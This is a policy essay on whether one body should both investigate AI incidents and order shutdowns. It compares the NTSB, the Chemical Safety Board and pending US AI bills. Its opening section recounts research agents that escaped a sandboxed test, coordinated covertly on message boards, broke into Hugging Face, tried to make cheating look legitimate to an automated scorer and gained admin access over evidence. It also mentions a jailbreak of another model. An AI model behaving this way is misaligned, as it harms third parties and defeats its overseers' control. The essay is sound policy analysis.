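# Separating AI incident investigation from the power to order shutdowns

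## What investigating an AI incident and ordering a shutdown each involve

After a serious accident, government officials must explain how it happened and decide whether the machine, plant or product involved may stay in use. Some public bodies do both jobs, while others do only one. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes but cannot ground a plane, and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot close a plant. Lawmakers now face the choice of whether one body should do both jobs for artificial intelligence, and a case from July 2026 illustrates fairly fully what each job involves.

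### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, meaning programs that plan and carry out long tasks with computer tools, in closed environments designed to keep them off the open internet. It also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on its production systems and copied four private code repositories. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed most of this to a research model it had never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells in a more restricted form.

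Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. It went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still could not identify the model behind them, according to Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking the company's own network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that both firms were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

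OpenAI then investigated itself, with the security firm CrowdStrike among its advisers. It also invited in two non-profit AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that an oversight in the test had made impossible to solve, and they pooled their efforts to cheat.

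### What the outside reviewers could and could not see

OpenAI gave the three reviewers about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Twice, after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI asked them back and supplied more, and each time they revised their findings substantially. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

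The reviewers handed most of the reading to AI agents because single transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. One researcher jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

OpenAI set the firmer limits. It restricted the review to 26 June to 13 July and could strike out anything that was not already public. The reviewers agreed seven questions with the company, about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. None concerned the staff's decisions to let the tests continue. The agreement also excluded whether the safeguards were adequate, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's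 planned repairs would work. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, so the reviewers did not examine that either. The question of a wider pattern soon became relevant when a different team of researchers found another message board, with roughly 18,000 messages, that OpenAI's agents had started in May on a German wiki page, as CBS News reported in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

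METR had asked for more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry must include running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, and searching the training data for similar episodes. At OpenAI, the reviewers could not run the research model that did most of the damage.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging other firms from inviting outsiders in. They said this worry affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is unusually honest, and it is awkward because METR has no power to punish anybody. Any investigator who can only come in by invitation has a reason to avoid offending the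 companies.

### Four terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer or operator allowed. The July events meet both criteria. *Incident investigation* means establishing what happened and why, to prevent a repeat. OpenAI, METR and Redwood were all doing that, within the limits just described.

*Enforcement* means using legal power to compel or punish, whether by an order, a fine or the withdrawal of a permission. It began early in this case. *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (MLex, 2026) describes a letter from early August in which fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep every record relating to the intrusion and warned that the company might have broken state and federal law. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the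 Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has since opened an inquiry, as have a Senate subcommittee and several individual attorneys general. Florida's attorney general has filed a motion for a temporary injunction, a court order that binds a party while its case is pending.

A *shutdown order* is a binding government order to stop, suspend or restrict an AI system. Unlike a fine, which punishes past conduct, this enforcement tool is aimed at what the system may do next. OpenAI stopped its tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. The company took these steps itself, so none of them was a shutdown order in the legal sense.

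### Two questions on two clocks

An investigator works out why an event happened, while an official with shutdown power decides whether a system must stop now. On 20 July OpenAI's staff had barely started to work out the cause, but the compromised systems, an alert and a set of matching credentials were enough to justify switching off a test.

The explanation took much longer and kept changing. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had broken in to cheat on their test, expecting to find its reference solutions there; Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary. OpenAI at first treated the affair mainly as a security problem. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it only later came to see a problem of misalignment, meaning that the models had resorted to methods their developers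 did not intend. On 26 August, 37 days after the tests stopped, Wijk and colleagues offered a different motive from Hugging Face's. The agents seemed mainly to want to know how the automated scorer worked, and stealing the answers was secondary. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, so they were looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, but OpenAI had never built such a check.

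Which of these accounts is right matters a great deal for preventing a repeat, but it made no difference to the decision to stop the tests on 20 July. If the agents were looking for answers, a developer might do much to prevent a repeat by hiding the answers better. If they were trying to deceive whoever marked their work, the problem is deeper and involves how the models learned to behave and how far anyone can trust the records they leave.

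The two jobs differ in how much proof they need as well as in speed. An investigator can publish a finding as probable and correct it later, but engineers and lawmakers will rely on it, so it should at least be more likely true than false. Punishment requires more proof. Weil argues that to win a claim against OpenAI, a plaintiff would have to establish what counts as reasonable care in testing such a model and then prove that the company breached that standard, while the company holds the relevant evidence.

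A shutdown can be justified on much less. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous system keeps running, and *C* the cost of stopping a safe one. Leaving the system on carries an expected loss of *pL*. Stopping it carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is therefore the better choice once

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If leaving a dangerous system running does nine times as much harm as stopping a safe one, the threshold is one in ten. An official could then rightly stop a system that is probably harmless. Nobody has good figures for *L* or *C* in such a case, and officials will disagree about them, but the formula shows why a standard of proof that suits an accident report would be far too strict for an emergency. Many legal systems therefore allow an *interim order*, a temporary shutdown order made before the cause of an incident is known.

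To lift such an order, however, an official needs to know a good deal about the cause, or at least whether the repair has dealt with it. For example, on 5 July, before the break-in, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had taken control of a piece of shared software in the test environment. They took the software offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. From 8 July, agents got out again through a separate, previously unknown weakness in the same software.

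Stopping a system can also hinder an investigation. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could not run the model. Stopping a system too late can also compromise the evidence. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the software that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the record in any way that matters, but they could not rule it out. An investigator would have wanted an earlier stop, followed by supervised access to the stopped model.

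### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether to stop a system can err by leaving a dangerous one running (a *missed danger*) or by stopping a safe one (a *needless shutdown*).

The clearest missed danger dates from 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the same hacking test and saw that agents were using shared software as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. There had been an earlier chance to act. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but adds that the leaders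 in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time. That may well be true, and it would be unfair to judge the people on call in June as if they had known what was coming. Still, they were only deciding whether to pause an internal test, which would have caused very little disruption.

Needless shutdowns are harder to find than missed dangers, which tend to become apparent on their own. When OpenAI switched off the models derived from its research model, it may have stopped some that would never have harmed anyone, and no one will learn which. This makes it difficult to count both errors accurately, and anyone judging a body with shutdown power will see its missed dangers far more often than its needless shutdowns.

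### Who should hold the two powers

A *combined body* is one organisation that both investigates incidents and can order shutdowns. *Separated bodies* are an investigator without enforcement power and a different organisation that enforces. In June and July OpenAI was, in effect, a private combined body. Its staff investigated the alert and advised on whether to stop, and its own report is the main public account of that advice. The comparison is limited, since a company has a commercial interest in its tests that a regulator would not share.

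Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, criticised the outside review as weak in the Guardian on 8 September 2026. They argued that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." AInauten News' *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation* (2026) carries the article's headline and opening, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the argument at length. Arnold and Llerena had long thought the legal duties to report such events were too weak. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* supports their view, explaining that the state's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report this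 incident.

One proposal calls for a federal investigator modeled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony and to bring in outside experts such as METR. The proposal would protect developers by opening inquiries only on clear triggers, limiting each inquiry to the incident, legally protecting certain confidential information, and giving one agency priority over the others.

The limits that OpenAI set on its reviewers support most of this. An investigator with a subpoena could have asked about the advice of 27 June, looked beyond 13 July, and insisted on supervised access to the research model. The enforcement inquiries opened since then have some power to compel evidence, so OpenAI's consent matters less than it did in September. But enforcers look first for violations, and Nguyen and colleagues worry that even their inquiries may dwell on "rogue" models and neglect the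 test's design and management's decisions, which would risk helping the company defend itself.

The powers that Arnold and Llerena ask for in the passages Common Dreams quotes are all powers to obtain evidence. None would let the new body stop a system, so someone else would have to make that decision, quite possibly before the investigation had finished and on the investigators' preliminary advice. Congress could instead give the new body the power to order shutdowns as well, so that it could act on what it learned without having to persuade another agency. But sooner or later it would have to investigate an incident involving a system it had allowed to run, and every company facing a shutdown would have to win it over. Would a body with both powers be more likely than separate bodies to defend its own past decisions, or to be talked out of acting?

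## How the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board work without enforcement power

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Nobody died. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces the safety rules for US civil aviation, grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug. On 24 January it cleared them to return to service once each had passed an inspection. The NTSB voted on the cause seventeen months later, on 24 June 2025.

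American aviation normally leaves enforcement to a regulator, the FAA, and investigation to a separate agency, the NTSB. The door-plug case is a useful example because the NTSB faulted the FAA as well as Boeing.

### From the wreckage to the vote

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, the more serious railway, marine and pipeline accidents, and selected road crashes. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year. It had 416 employees in September 2025, so it sends full teams only to serious accidents, and they leave within hours.

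The team's powers come from the *National Transportation Safety Board* chapter of the U.S. Code. Once investigators have shown their credentials and a written notice, they may enter any property where an accident happened or where wreckage lies, and do anything necessary to investigate. In the Portland case, that included a schoolteacher's back yard, where the missing plug had landed. Anyone who knowingly removes or hides part of a crashed aircraft without authority risks up to ten years in prison. The board alone decides how to test the wreckage, who will carry out each test and who may watch. It can also require a manufacturer and its suppliers to hand over design data so that its own engineers can simulate the accident, a right the reviewers at OpenAI did not have.

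The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records, but it cannot punish a refusal. It has to sue in a federal district court, which can order the person to comply and treat further refusal as contempt. In the Boeing case, investigators established that factory workers had removed the door plug to repair rivets and put it back without its four bolts. They asked for the record of that work, and Boeing replied that it had none. A subpoena is no help when a record doesn't exist, and an AI investigator would likewise depend on the logs a developer had chosen to keep.

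Other federal agencies may still look into an accident, but the NTSB's investigation usually takes priority. The main exception is that the board must give up its priority to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, concludes that someone may have caused the accident by an intentional criminal act. Transport lawyers can usually tell a bombing from a metal fault, but the July break-in would be much harder to classify, since software planned the attack and, as far as anyone has shown, no person ordered it.

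### The party system

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, engine and signalling system, so it relies on experts from the companies involved in an accident. Under its party system, it invites organisations to join an investigation if their staff or products played a part in the accident and they can offer technical knowledge. In the door-plug case, the parties included Boeing, Alaska Airlines, the pilots' union and the FAA. Their experts join working groups, each led by an NTSB specialist, on subjects such as the aircraft's structure or its maintenance records. The parties help establish the facts and may send the board proposed findings, but they do not write the analysis or vote on the result. The board does not allow lawyers or insurers to represent a party.

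Under the party system, the company takes part in the NTSB's investigation, but the NTSB sets the questions. METR was in the opposite position last August, when its staff were guests of OpenAI and worked within limits OpenAI set. If the NTSB wants to publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, it must normally give the company notice and a chance to comment, but it does not need the company's consent.

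The weakness of the party system is that the people who know most about a design are often the ones who will be held responsible for it, and an investigator who relies on them may come to see the accident as they do. Boeing had more at stake than any other party, and its engineers saw evidence months before the public did, while the passengers suing the company were not parties to the investigation. Including the parties could still make the findings more accurate, because they have different interests and can correct one another. A pilots' union, for example, will notice if a manufacturer overstates the role of pilot error.

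The NTSB can also remove a party from an investigation or limit what it sees. In June 2024 a Boeing executive discussed unpublished details of an investigation with reporters. The board let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to investigative information and barred it from questioning other participants at a public hearing that August. The board could impose this kind of punishment without a court, and it had force because Boeing badly wanted to see the evidence.

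### Probable cause, and the reply the government must give

The president appoints the NTSB's five members with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party, and at least three must qualify through technical or professional knowledge of transport safety. The members vote on the "probable cause" of each major accident. Other agencies can take part in the investigation, but the law bars them from this decision, and it separately bars the secretary of transportation, whose department includes the FAA.

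The exclusion mattered in the door-plug case. The board found that the plug came off because Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that the FAA, which had grounded the aircraft within a day, had contributed to the accident because its inspections and audits failed to address repeated and systemic problems in how Boeing removed and recorded parts. FAA staff might have reached the same conclusion about their own agency, but they probably would not have reached it as quickly or published it as plainly.

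The NTSB then issues safety recommendations, which nobody is legally bound to follow. When one goes to the secretary of transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt it in part or refuse. It must propose a timetable for whatever it adopts and give reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply together. The law sets no deadline for the department to finish the work. It also doesn't require private companies, which receive many of the recommendations, to reply in this way.

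The law recognises urgent recommendations, meant to prevent immediate loss or death, which the NTSB can issue before its final vote. The board could have urged the FAA to ground the MAX 9 in the first days, for example, if the FAA had not already done so. An investigator without shutdown power can therefore still press for an interim order, but another body must be willing to issue it.

By September 2025 the NTSB had issued 15,682 recommendations. In its budget request, the board credits them with many of the safety features in today's aircraft, trains and cars, and attributes this influence to its reputation for objectivity and thoroughness. That is probably largely true, but an agency asking Congress for money has a strong incentive to describe its work this way, and the number of recommendations doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

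### Why Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation

The NTSB was not fully separate from the Department of Transportation at first. A 1958 law had already separated aviation rule-making from crash investigation, according to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*. In 1966 Congress gathered most federal transport agencies into the new department. The Senate Government Operations Committee's *SGOC report on 1966 DOT Act* (1966) described a plan to move the entire FAA (then the Federal Aviation Agency) into the department and create an independent, bipartisan safety board there. The board opened in 1967, and its members made their own decisions, but the department did much of its housekeeping and bookkeeping, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974).

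The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 ended that arrangement. Congress explained in the statute that proper investigation requires vigorous inquiry into accidents in industries that other agencies regulate, continual review of those agencies' rules and practices, and conclusions that may be critical of an agency or its officials. It found that no federal agency can do this properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" from every other part of the government.

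The argument rests on the investigator's need to criticise the regulator, not on any official having behaved badly, and there is some evidence that none had. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223 Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975), the file sent to President Ford before he signed the bill, contains a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending. OMB accepted that many people saw the NTSB as part of the Department of Transportation but added that no one appeared to doubt its independence in investigating accidents or making recommendations. OMB and the department had both wanted to keep the board in the department.

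OMB was hardly neutral, since a fully independent board would be harder for a president to manage. Still, if its memo was right, the NTSB had spent seven years in the same department as the FAA without any visible damage to its judgement, and Congress separated them as a precaution. The memo also shows that an investigator can have a good deal of independence inside a larger organisation, provided that its members decide what to publish. Congress seems to have disliked the appearance of dependence and the risk of future pressure. Those are respectable reasons, but they rest on predictions about how officials would behave.

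The Senate's version of the bill would have let the board intervene in other agencies' hearings and rule-making to argue for safety. OMB and the department objected, and the two chambers dropped the idea from the final text. The Senate also wanted the department to answer recommendations within 60 days, but the law now allows 90. Ford signed the bill in January 1975 but complained about a provision that requires the NTSB to send its budget requests to Congress and the president at the same time. That provision is still law, and it lets Congress see what the board asked for before the White House makes any cuts.

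### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and modeled it on the NTSB, though the board did not open until 1998. The Senate committee that wrote the bill gave two reasons for keeping the board separate from the regulators, and both bear on whether one AI body should both investigate incidents and order shutdowns.

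The committee thought an agency that both wrote rules and investigated accidents would be slow to admit that its own rules had been inadequate. It wrote that, in practice, such agencies tended to look for broken rules and neglect causes that involved no violation, but it gave no figures for this. Jordan Barab, a former senior official at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, draws a similar distinction in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). He says OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mainly ask whether a company broke a regulation, while the CSB can also look at fatigue, maintenance and management. After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the CSB traced the leak to poor planning, poor communication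 between operators and deferred maintenance.

The committee also worried that the EPA might not use its new authority to prevent chemical accidents at all if the choice were left entirely to the agency. Detailed deadlines might have forced the agency to act, but the senators thought it was too early to set them. Instead they created a board that would publish recommendations the EPA had to answer. The U.S. Senate report calls this "organizational tension", and it shows that a separate investigator can also serve to embarrass a reluctant regulator into acting.

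The law reproduced in the CSB's *Legislative Authority* gives the board powers that closely resemble the NTSB's. Its staff can enter a site after a serious release, inspect records and take samples. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents and order companies to answer written questions. No other agency may review its reports before publication, and no court may review them at all. If the board sends a recommendation to the EPA or to the secretary of labor, whose department includes OSHA, the recipient must reply in writing within 180 days and explain any refusal. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer the NTSB's recommendations.

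The law also lets the CSB include the text of a proposed rule or order in its recommendations. The Senate committee wanted it to do this wherever possible, with a schedule for compliance. In principle, the board could investigate an explosion, draft an order to make the plant safe, and send it to the EPA ready for signature. An AI incident investigator could do the same with a shutdown order. The agency that received the draft would still have to decide for itself whether to issue the order, which would protect a company against the investigator's mistakes but would also take time.

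### The attempts to abolish the CSB

The CSB is small even for a safety investigator, with fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million. President Trump has repeatedly proposed cutting that budget to zero, starting in his first term, and Congress has preserved it each time, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*. Congress rejected one such plan, which would have closed the board by October 2025, according to Ludwig's (2026) *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* in the campaigning outlet Truthout.

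The administration tried again to close the CSB in its budget for fiscal year 2027, arguing that the board duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. The work does partly overlap. After a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, ruptured on 26 May 2026 and killed 11 people, the EPA, OSHA and the state's labour department all investigated alongside the CSB, which opened its inquiry within a day. All four wanted access to the same tank and presumably to many of the same witnesses. But KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) quotes Marty Cohen of the University of Washington, who says that the others will look for violations while the CSB tries to find out what went wrong. Closing the board would avoid duplicate interviews, but most of the broader inquiry would be lost unless Congress also changed the missions of the EPA and OSHA.

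In June 2026 a House subcommittee's bill proposed cutting the CSB's budget by more than 40 per cent, to about $8.2 million. The full appropriations committee instead approved about $14 million, about the same as the year before, but the House, the Senate and the president still had to agree. Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'* reported that Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the member of Congress for Longview, said in May that three of the board's five legally established seats were vacant.

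Even so, the CSB was still working in the autumn. In September it published its report on an explosion fifteen months earlier at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) summarises the report's findings that valves opened by mistake had let flammable gas flow back into a furnace and that the explosion did $95 million of damage.

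The CSB's troubles qualify the case for separation. The 1990 law protects the board from the EPA and the Department of Labor, but not from an annual vote on its funding. A combined body would face the same vote, so this risk doesn't justify giving the investigator shutdown power. It does suggest that the designers of an AI investigator should consider its funding as carefully as its legal independence. A regulator can charge for licences, if the law allows it, and the companies it licenses need it to keep operating. A small investigator has no such customers, and the people who benefit most from its work are those whose accidents it prevents.

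### What the two boards lack

The NTSB says it has no authority to regulate or initiate enforcement action. The common phrase "no enforcement power" is less accurate, because both boards have considerable enforcement power over their own investigations. The NTSB can sue people who break certain of its aircraft accident rules, and they then face a civil penalty of up to $1,000 a day. The CSB's information requests have the same legal standing as those from the head of the EPA, and the board's chair can enforce them under the EPA's provisions. After a release in 2015, a company argued that the CSB's subpoenas could cover only the cause of that event, and a district judge partly agreed. A federal appeals court then upheld the board's authority to ask about possible future releases too, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases*.

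The NTSB also has a role in enforcement, separate from its investigations. It cannot take away a pilot's licence, but if the FAA suspends or revokes one, the pilot can appeal to the NTSB, which can overturn the decision. The board hears similar appeals from mariners against the Coast Guard, and from people whom the FAA has fined. The FAA can challenge a ruling in a federal appeals court if it thinks the ruling will seriously harm its work, but the court must accept the board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The law does not let people appeal airworthiness directives to the board. These orders cover a whole type of aircraft, and the FAA used one to ground the MAX 9.

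The NTSB's role in hearing appeals, such as those from pilots who have lost their licences, complicates its use as a model for AI. An expert, independent board that heard developers' appeals against shutdown orders could correct a needless shutdown without being able to order one, but it would also have decisions of its own to defend. If the NTSB restores a pilot's licence and the pilot then crashes, the board must investigate an accident that its own ruling made possible. In this respect, the NTSB is a less clear example of separation than its reputation suggests, and the CSB, which hears no such appeals, is a better one.

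Neither board can force anyone to correct a danger it finds. The boards can make rules about their own work, such as which accidents people must report to them, but they cannot write binding safety rules for aircraft or chemical plants. They also cannot fine a company for running an unsafe operation, initiate a licence suspension or order anyone to stop operating. The FAA does these things in aviation. If a chemical plant presents an imminent and substantial danger, the EPA can ask a federal court for emergency relief or issue its own orders. Congress has also barred the use of the boards' conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so their reports do not become an indirect penalty.

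Neither the NTSB nor the CSB can make anyone adopt its recommendations. Federal departments must at least respond, but a private company can ignore them. In 2023 the CSB sent five recommendations to Yenkin-Majestic, an Ohio resin maker, after an explosion killed a worker. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* reports that by September 2026 the board had sent two more letters without getting a substantive reply. The company did respond to federal prosecutors, pleading guilty on 1 September to charges over the same explosion.

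## How AI laws and bills divide the two powers

The United States has settled who can ground an aircraft and who investigates a crash, but not who can shut down an AI system or who investigates an AI incident. Congress is considering several competing bills, and the government has already pushed a company into withdrawing two AI models without any law written for the purpose. The arrangements differ in who receives incident reports, who can compel evidence, who can order a shutdown and who hears the company's appeal.

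### A stop without a statute

In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Developers could decline, and the order ruled out mandatory licences, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. About two weeks later the administration took much more forceful action.

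Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) recount in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed earlier that month that governments should be able to block dangerous releases, but he refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify pulling the models. The administration then imposed export controls on them. Anthropic said it could not identify foreign users in real time, so it withdrew both models from the public everywhere.

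Outsiders had little evidence to check. Lau and colleagues mention no published government technical finding and no independent reviewer. Four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for the legal basis of the controls. Dean Ball, main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, complained that its approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself." Ball was not neutral, since he was about to join OpenAI, which had to deal with the same officials. Officials may well have tested the jailbreak in private, and they had a good reason not to publish the details, which could help people misuse the model.

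White House officials first said they would allow a re-release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 on 26 June, and it lifted the controls completely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to grade the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick reserved the right to revisit the matter if Anthropic did not meet its commitments.

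The government therefore first demanded a guarantee and then accepted a specific repair. The public record doesn't show whether the first demand was excessive, which would make the shutdown needless, or the final one was too weak, which would mean officials left a danger in place. There was also no set procedure for an appeal. Anthropic negotiated with the administration that had imposed the controls, while Legion LegalTech, a legal software firm with developers in Canada, sued the government over the harm to its business.

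Late in June the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models to a small set of vetted organisations. OpenAI had not planned this restriction, but it complied without an order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give one department the power both to investigate AI incidents and to order shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu also cited the June case, in which he said the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" invoked an export law, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*.

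Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), that department is Homeland Security. Its secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal networks and helps companies protect theirs. The bill covers an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices, and the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

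Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its system, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. There would be no government switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself, and that officials could start by limiting access or disabling one capability. An incident would then go through these steps:

1. The company reports a "covered incident" to the secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
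2. The secretary can subpoena witnesses and documents and investigate, inside the country or abroad.
3. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary determines whether a covered incident has occurred.
4. If so, the secretary can order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown.
5. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is) and its operating records. It must also tell users, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks by audit or inspection.
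6. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the law treats the petition as refused.
7. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the secretary to show the company the evidence behind it. Congress would receive a report on each order, but the department would not have to publish an account of the cause the way the NTSB does. The secretary would review their own judgement first, before any review by a court.

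An investigation could also call the department's own earlier decisions into question. Every year it would decide by rule which companies and systems the law covers, and it would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. It could then have to investigate a system that its rule had left out, or a shutdown that failed even though the company had followed the department's standards.

Unusually for an emergency power, an order requires the secretary to find that an incident *has occurred*, so even a grave risk is not enough. Some definitions of an incident do cover events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Other unintended conduct counts only if it has caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The 15-day reporting period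 is also too long for an emergency like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

The bill's largest gap is that it may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the event that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The break-in began inside such a test, with a research model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists whether the bill would cover that kind of incident as an open question. The department could argue that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is no longer controlled once agents escape from it to attack another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's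 lawyers would surely use that phrase. The revenue test is another obstacle because OpenAI earned nothing from the research model, although it did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

CISA would also need enough people to do both jobs. In September, House Democrats arguing for their bill to assess the agency's staffing said that nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, had been fired or pushed out since January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. An agency short of technical staff would probably have to take people off investigations to handle emergencies.

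### The FRONTIER Act

A second bipartisan bill would give the shutdown power to the Department of Commerce. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

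The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The developer must give the verifier access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary then consults the under secretary and decides whether to suspend or restrict the model, but does not need the under secretary's agreement.

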